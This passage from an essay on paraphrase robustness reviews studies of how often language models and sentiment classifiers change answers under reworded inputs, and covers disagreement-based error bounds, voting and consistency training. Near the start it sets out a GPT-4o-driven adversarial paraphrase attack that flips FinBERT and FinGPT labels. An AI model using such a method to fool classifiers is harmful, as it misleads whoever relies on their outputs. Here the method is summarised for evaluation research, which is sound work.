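Some of the highest published rates come from financial news. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to find rewordings that change the label a financial sentiment model assigns. Their targets were the classifier FinBERT and FinGPT, a language model adapted to finance. The newsletter writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviewed the version that appeared in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2026 and describes the method:

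1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence.
2. A program scores each paraphrase by its similarity to the original according to GPT-4o, divided by its similarity according to the target model. A high score means that GPT-4o treats the two sentences as close and the target model treats them as different.
3. GPT-4o checks that the paraphrase keeps the sentiment.
4. The researchers try the three best candidates on the target model.

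On Financial PhraseBank, FinBERT changed its label for 30 percent of the sentences and FinGPT for 22 percent. On two other datasets, FinBERT's rates were 54 and 50 percent, and FinGPT's were in the low 40s. tommijohnsen calls the attack black-box, meaning that it uses only the target model's answers. The working paper's abstract describes it as white-box. That term fits better because the attack's second step needs the target model's internal representation of each sentence.

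The successful rewrites expose weaknesses in the models. FinBERT treated "fell" as negative even when a loss had fallen. It also labeled a neutral forecast negative when the rewrite said that sales would "fall between" two figures. Both models had trouble with rewrites that gave the old and new profits without a word such as "rose". An ordinary writer could happen to use any of these wordings in a paraphrase.

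But these flip rates don't estimate how often that would happen. Suppose every paraphrase of every sentence had an independent 3 percent chance of changing the label. Someone who tried one paraphrase per sentence would report a flip rate of 3 percent. Someone who tried 25 per sentence and counted a flip if any of them changed the label would report 53 percent (1 − 0.97²⁵) for the same classifier.

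Real paraphrases of one sentence aren't independent, so this calculation can't be reversed to find the typical rate. But if a search finds at least one flip among 25 paraphrases for 54 percent of the sentences, then at least 54 / 25, or about 2 percent, of all the paraphrases change the label. The typical rate could be close to that or many times higher. Measuring it would require testing a paraphrase chosen at random from each sentence's 25.

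The success rate also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) search for words that disrupt the target model, then turn them into fluent text. They report a success rate of 93.4 percent in tests that include FinBERT and Financial PhraseBank. Leippold and Turetken's rate for that classifier and dataset was 30 percent. The increase is probably due more to the search than to any difference in how FinBERT handles ordinary wording.

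### Questions about facts, mathematics and opinions

*FLUKE* allows the fairest comparison with other tasks because it uses nearly the same kinds of edit and score for each. Averaged over the five language models and all the edits, the score was about 5 for sentiment, 7 for spotting contradictions in a dialogue and 10 for deciding which person a pronoun refers to, all tasks with two possible answers. Changing active sentences to passive gave scores of about 10 to 31 on pronouns but only 3 to 10 on sentiment, perhaps because it reverses the order of the two people and leaves the opinion words alone. On school mathematics problems, the average over a smaller set of edits was about 3. Sentiment therefore seems fairly stable compared with the other tasks, though not the most stable.

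Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each question had four options, and GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of it. Across the original and its paraphrases, a model gave more than one answer for an average of 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and three different answers for 1.6 to 4.8 percent.

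This average mixes very different models. Six of the 34 were right only about a quarter of the time, with nearly identical scores on each benchmark. They probably chose the same option almost every time, which would make them look almost perfectly consistent. Without them, the average disagreement would be higher. The paraphrases, however, could have raised the average, since Lunardi and colleagues checked them only automatically and write that they need further validation.

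Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. They discarded those that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model and a two-way entailment test to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 percent had exactly the same meaning. The 13 models gave free-form answers, which the researchers graded as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted.

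The share of questions with more than one grade ranged from 4 to 48 percent across models and datasets. For GPT-4.1, it was 30 percent on SimpleQA (a set of hard factual questions), 21 percent on TruthfulQA, 15 percent on school mathematics and 8 percent on a harder mathematics set. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were generally more consistent. On school mathematics, the share fell from 48 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 16 percent for the largest. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering also made them more consistent.

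The lowest figure, 4 percent, was for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA. On a subset of SimpleQA, the model left about 95 percent of the questions unanswered, so its grade was nearly always "not attempted". The low figure therefore doesn't mean the model was especially good with paraphrases.

Opinion questions are closer to sentiment classification because the answers come from a short list and readers may disagree about them. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models to answer yes, no or neither to 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to alignment and reasoning training than to size, but the five models differ in all these ways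 at once, so comparing them can't really separate the effects.

The effect of each kind of rewording may also depend on the task. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model either replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences without changing the words. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for rearranged sentences.

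Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on words than on grammar. However, in one of their examples, replacing words with synonyms turned the answers "Hierarchy of needs" and "Expectancy-value", both technical terms in psychology, into "Ladder of necessities" and "Anticipation-benefit", which are not. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from damaged questions. In *FLUKE*'s sentiment test, by contrast, switching from active to passive voice changed the label slightly more often than replacing words did, though with 100 pairs per edit the difference could easily be due to chance.

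### Why these rates don't rank the tasks

Much of the gap between the 3 percent rate for sentiment and the 15 to 30 percent rate for multiple-choice questions could come from the number of rewrites. Suppose a model changes its answer on 3 percent of individual rewrites. With five rewrites per question, it will give more than one answer on 3 to 15 percent of the questions, depending on how often the changes fall on the same questions. The 15 to 30 percent found by Lunardi and colleagues could therefore correspond to changed answers on as few as 3 to 6 percent of individual rewrites.

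The number of possible answers also affects how often a model changes its answer. Two random guesses differ half the time with two options and three quarters of the time with four. Guessing was also more common in the multiple-choice study, where the average model answered only 53 to 71 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. Models are much more accurate on film reviews, which limits how often their labels can change.

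The table lists the studies that measured agreement or broken expectations. "Repeats" refers to calls with exactly the same text and instruction.

| Study | Reworded text | Who checked the rewrites | Models | Measure | Result | Repeats subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Film-review sentences | Four people per edit | 8 | Right on one version, wrong on the other | 3–8% on paraphrase-like edits | No |
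| Cho and colleagues | Film-review sentences | The researchers, for a sample of failures | 3 | Broken expectations, including typos and edits meant to change the answer | 25% | Measured, not subtracted |
| Karanam and Bhargav | Short reviews | Nobody, only fixed editing rules | 1 | Flip rate | 0–3.5% | No |
| Leippold and Turetken | Financial sentences | GPT-4o | 2 | Flip rate on rewrites chosen to fool the model | 22–54% | No |
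| Lunardi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Automatic checks | 34 | More than one answer in six versions | 15–30% | No |
| Faghih and colleagues | Factual and mathematics questions | Two models, and people for a sample | 13 | More than one grade across the versions | 4–48% | No |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Opinion questions | People | 5 | Several measures of stability | DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash most stable | No |
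| Maiti and Chowdhury | Instruction for sorting news | The researchers | 8 | Same label under both instructions | Often above 90% | Measured, not subtracted |

The last column can matter a lot. In Maiti and Chowdhury's news experiment, Qwen2.5-7B changed 5.9 percent of its labels. Subtracting its repeat disagreement of about 1.5 percent would lower that to a little over 4 percent. If repeats caused as many changes in *FLUKE*, they would account for about half of the 3 percent found for most language models. They may well cause fewer there, since the general models ran at temperature 0. None of the sentiment studies in the table makes this subtraction.

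## Does disagreement show that the model is wrong?

If a review has one correct label and a classifier gives different labels to two faithful versions of it, at least one of those labels is wrong. A researcher can conclude this without knowing the correct label, so disagreement sets a lower bound on the error rate. With $N$ version sets, $V$ versions in each and $n_{ic}$ versions of review $i$ labeled $c$, the bound is

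$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{NV}\sum_i\max_c n_{ic}$$

The number of correct labels in each set can't exceed the size of the largest group of matching labels, so the formula counts the remaining labels as errors. With one rewrite per review, the lower bound on the error rate is half the flip rate.

In the earlier example of 100 reviews in five versions each, eight sets split 4 to 1, so the lower bound on the error rate is 8 out of 500 labels, or 1.6 percent. If five of the unanimous sets have the wrong label, they add 25 errors that don't affect the bound, and the true error rate is at least 6.6 percent. It is 11.4 percent if the majority is also wrong in all eight split sets.

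Agreement gives no useful upper bound on the error rate. With two labels, swapping "positive" and "negative" in every answer leaves the flip rate, observed agreement and kappa unchanged, but turns 95 percent accuracy into 5 percent. From the labels alone, a researcher could conclude only that the error rate in this example lies between 1.6 and 98.4 percent.

The lower bound on the error rate holds whether the wording or chance caused the disagreement, because if a model labels the same text positive on one call and negative on the next, one of those answers is still wrong. A researcher measuring the effect of wording has to subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, but should keep it when bounding the error rate.

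With one rewrite per review, a flip rate of $f$ and label drift of $d$, the lower bound on the error rate falls from $f/2$ to $(f-d)/2$. If the flip rate is 8 percent, the error rate must be at least 4 percent when every rewrite is faithful, but this minimum drops to 1.5 percent when 5 percent of the rewrites changed the opinion. If readers disagree about a review's sentiment, a flip may not involve a wrong label.

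Disagreement can expose many mistakes that a test on the original wording misses. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original logic questions correctly but was consistent across the reformulations in only 60.3 percent of the 350 families of questions. So it got the original right and another version wrong in at least 38.6 percent of the families. The reformulations included double negations and contrapositives (which turn "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A"), which are harder than ordinary paraphrases. Passive voice was the easiest change for most models.

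Other mistakes never show up as disagreement. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models science and trivia questions. When a model's most probable answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the mistake self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent mistakes, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for disagreement may therefore miss a growing share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues didn't reword the questions. Doing so might have exposed some of the self-consistent mistakes.

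### Does disagreement predict which answers are wrong?

A bound on the overall error rate doesn't identify the wrong answers. Disagreement helps identify them only if mistakes are more common where the labels disagree. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

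Three experiments with reworded questions suggest that disagreement can help show when a model is wrong, though none of them involved sentiment. In an early one, *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024), Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models answered multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered ten rewordings of a question, and its confidence was the share of rewordings that got the most common answer. The AUROC reached 0.95 in the best case. The paper's baseline assigns 100 percent confidence to every answer, so its AUROC can only be 0.5. A fairer comparison is with the probabilities the models computed for their answers, which had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.82. The best kind of rewording did better than these probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

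However, the rewording itself caused some of the detected mistakes. In the case with the AUROC of 0.95, Mistral 7B got 86.6 percent of the original questions right, but its most common answer across the rewordings was right for only 67.8 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. One question asked which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the right answer was saliva in the mouth. A longer version added "through enzyme secretion", which points toward two wrong options, enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine.

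Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separated the effect of rewording a question from that of asking it more than once. They gave GPT-3.5 open-ended questions and compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six wordings. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85 on trivia questions, and from 0.67 to 0.70 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The gain depended on the model. With 12 answers to each trivia question, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version, which had not been further trained for chat.

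Cox and colleagues also split the variation in the answers into variation within each wording and variation between wordings. With four wordings and three answers to each, the two kinds predicted GPT-3.5's mistakes on trivia about equally well. Three answers per wording are too few to separate them cleanly, but the result suggests that someone looking for likely mistakes should count both.

The third experiment used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90 percent of the time. The basic version works like this:

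1. Take questions with known answers and record how unlikely the model considers each right answer (1 minus its probability).
2. Find the threshold that about 90 percent of these scores don't exceed.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

Suppose the threshold for a sentiment classifier is 0.7. A review with probabilities of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative" has scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so the method returns only "positive". With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it returns both labels, which means the classifier is uncertain.

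In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores over several paraphrases of each multiple-choice question and trained a small network to compute better probabilities from the language model's internal states. On reworded questions with six options, the network alone cut the average prediction set from 2.89 answers to 1.37. Adding paraphrases to the network's training lowered the average to 1.36, and averaging the scores over six versions of each question lowered it only to 1.33. Averaging mainly made the sets more stable, reducing the number of answers that differed between the sets for an original question and its rewrite by about 16 percent. Without the network, averaging over paraphrases reduced the share of sets containing the right answer from 91 to 86 percent, below the 90 percent target.

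The 90 percent rate comes from the questions with known answers, not from agreement. It is an average over all questions, so the rate for one kind, such as sarcastic reviews, could be much lower.

The evidence for sentiment is limited. Shroff had a small Qwen model label 300 tweets ten times each, and disagreement among the labels predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65. But the tweets had no reference labels for sentiment, so Shroff used a majority vote of the model's answers as the correct label. A mistake that most of the ten answers shared would have counted as correct.

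Shroff's Yelp reviews have reference labels, and a RoBERTa classifier's confidence predicted its mistakes on them well. The classifier was right on 41.3 percent of the reviews where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 88.9 percent of the others. This supports the general idea that uncertain labels are more often wrong, but the uncertainty came from the classifier's probabilities for one text, not from disagreement across rewrites.

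Disagreement can't reveal the self-consistent mistakes that Tan and colleagues studied. A method based on variation among repeated answers detected inconsistent mistakes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent mistakes with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. This is almost true by definition, since they selected the self-consistent mistakes for their lack of variation.

Comparing two models can help reveal mistakes that one model makes consistently. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent mistake, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. The overlap would probably be larger with two sentiment labels, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

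### Voting over rewrites

If mistakes are scattered across wordings, a classifier can correct some of them by labeling several versions of a review and taking the most common label. Whether this helps depends on how often the majority is right. In the example with 100 reviews, voting can't change the five unanimous mistakes, so everything depends on the eight split sets:

| Split sets with a right majority | Error rate of single labels | Error rate after voting |
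|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 6.6% | 5% |
| 6 of 8 | 7.8% | 7% |
| 4 of 8 | 9.0% | 9% |
| 0 of 8 | 11.4% | 13% |

Voting across versions of a review makes the classifier's usual answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. If the classifier has an independent 80 percent chance of labeling each version correctly, a majority vote over five versions is right 94 percent of the time. If that chance is 40 percent, the vote is right only 32 percent of the time.

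*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tried this with sentiment classifiers on texts unlike those they were built for. The researchers trained BERT and T5 on Amazon reviews with three labels and gave Falcon 7B, a general language model, 16 examples in its prompt. The test texts came from three other collections, including SST-5. A Llama 2 model rewrote each text four times, either as plain paraphrases or in the style of the Amazon reviews. To combine the results for the original and its four rewrites, the researchers took a vote among each model's answers for T5 and Falcon, and averaged the probabilities for BERT.

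| Classifier | Original text only | With paraphrases | With rewrites in the Amazon style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| T5 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.8% |

The method helped the two trained classifiers but hurt the general language model, the kind most rewording tests now use. For BERT, Amazon-style rewrites corrected many more labels than they spoiled on positive and neutral texts, but spoiled slightly more than they corrected on negative texts. The instruction for these rewrites allowed changes to details "if necessary", so label drift may explain some of the new mistakes.

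Part of BERT's gain probably comes from the rewriting rather than from combining several answers. The rewrites made unfamiliar texts look more like BERT's training data. On new Amazon reviews, which already matched the style of that data, BERT's accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. In Shroff's experiment, a single paraphrase was enough to raise RoBERTa's accuracy.

In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) compared voting over rewrites with voting over repeated answers to the same text. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 400 items from each of six benchmarks, including IMDB. Compared with a single call, voting over rewrites raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and voting over repeats by 0.9 points.

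More disagreement did not mean a larger gain from voting. On the five benchmarks other than IMDB, answers were split on 27.4 percent of items with rewrites, 22.8 percent with repeats and 37.8 percent with added spelling mistakes. Yet voting over the misspelled versions gained only about 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that voting works best when the changes preserve the meaning, because corrupted inputs tend to add wrong answers.

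They left IMDB out of these disagreement rates because the model was so accurate that there was almost nothing to measure. The standard deviations they report for IMDB correspond to an accuracy of 94.5 percent for a single call and 95.5 percent for voting, whether the votes came from rewrites, repeats or misspelled texts. That is a gain of four reviews out of 400, which could easily be chance. The rewriter received the instruction and the review together, so it could reword either or both.

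Voting helps less as models get better. On general knowledge questions in 14 languages, voting over rewrites raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2 points for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. Spelling mistakes lowered Opus's accuracy from 88.25 to 87 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend voting mainly for tasks where a single call is right 40 to 80 percent of the time, and accuracy on film reviews is well above that range. They also warn that voting can amplify confident mistakes.

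One of Kozodoi and colleagues' examples shows how a majority vote can reject the right answer. The question consists of the words "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four possible effects. Haiku answered incorrectly with the original wording and two rewrites, and correctly with two other rewrites that asked about domestic sales. Kozodoi and colleagues count three votes to two for the right answer, but by this description the wrong answer wins. The two successful rewrites also made the question easier, because asking about sales rules out an option about prices.

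### Training a model to agree with itself

Voting leaves the model unchanged and costs several calls per review. Training can instead teach the model to give the majority answer from the start. The method that Hejabi and colleagues developed in *Flip-Flop Consistency* does this without using reference labels as training targets:

1. The model answers each item under 4 to 15 wordings of the instruction.
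2. If more than half of the answers match, the majority answer becomes the training target. Otherwise the method skips the item.
3. Training makes the target answer more probable under every wording.
4. It also pulls the probabilities under wordings that gave another answer, or gave the majority answer with less confidence, toward those under the most confident majority wordings.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, observed agreement rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points over the 11 datasets, and F1 rose by 8.9 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gains were 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1. Accuracy therefore usually improved along with agreement. But Hejabi and colleagues used reference labels to choose which stage of training to keep, so someone without labels might get worse results.

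The gains depended on the quality of the majority answers. The table shows Qwen's results on three datasets:

| Dataset | F1 of the majority answers before training | Agreement before and after | Average F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.1 | 85.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 → 81.6 |
| WSC (which person or thing does a pronoun refer to?) | 38.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
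| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 1.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WiC, 99.6 percent of the items had a majority answer, yet the F1 of those answers was close to zero, probably because the model gave nearly every item the same label. Training then made the model slightly more consistent but slightly worse. Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge that the majority answer may be wrong, especially in small or unbalanced datasets.

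Training for agreement can also hide errors that disagreement would have revealed. Suppose the majority is right in six of the eight split sets in the 100-review example, and training makes the model give the majority label every time. The error rate falls from 7.8 to 7 percent, but every set is now unanimous, so the lower bound on the error rate drops from 1.6 percent to zero. The labels give no sign of which seven reviews the model still gets wrong.

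### Consistency where nobody can check the answer

Reference labels revealed the failure on WiC, but some questions have none. Nobody knows for certain whether insects are conscious, so it is hard to reward a model for a good answer. People more often agree that two wordings of such a question should get the same answer, and a program can check whether they do. Oesterheld therefore hopes that training models to be consistent could make them better at philosophy.

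His preliminary experiment tested whether models that rate reworded critiques consistently also rate critiques well. He measured quality by how often a model ranked pairs of critiques in the wrong order, and inconsistency with the estimator described earlier. Across 32 models, the correlation between ranking errors and inconsistency was 0.38, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.64 by the usual calculation. He had excluded one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowered the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance, but barely changed the rank correlation, from 0.36 to 0.35.

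Better models tended to be more consistent, but the trend was not reliable. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. A colleague who reposted the results added that consistency rises with general ability, which could explain much of the correlation. If so, making a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it a better judge.

A comparison of different prompts for the same model comes closer to answering that question. Oesterheld tested 116 randomly assembled prompts on GPT-5 Nano, with the temperature also chosen at random, and checked whether the prompts that made the model more consistent also made it rank critiques better. The correlation was 0.24, which is weak but unlikely to be chance. For Claude 3 Haiku, with 105 prompts, it was only 0.03. He couldn't collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

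Sentiment classification could provide a stricter test, since a researcher can use reference labels to check whether consistent answers are correct. For example, the researcher could train a model, without the labels, to give the same answer to every rewording of a review. The researcher could then use the labels to count how many mistakes the training corrected and how many it turned into the wrong answer for every rewording. If the training reinforced mistakes even on film reviews, that would be a good reason to distrust it in philosophy.

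A success with film reviews would be harder to generalize. Models label about 95 percent of film reviews correctly, so the majority label is usually right and training toward it should mostly help. For philosophical questions, nobody knows how often the majority answer is right. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it however someone words the question.

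Harder reviews would make the test more relevant. A researcher could collect sarcastic or unusual reviews that have a clear sentiment to readers but that the model often gets wrong under every wording, and see whether training the model to give consistent answers still helps. Even then, the rate of unanimous mistakes on reviews couldn't be used to estimate the rate in philosophy.
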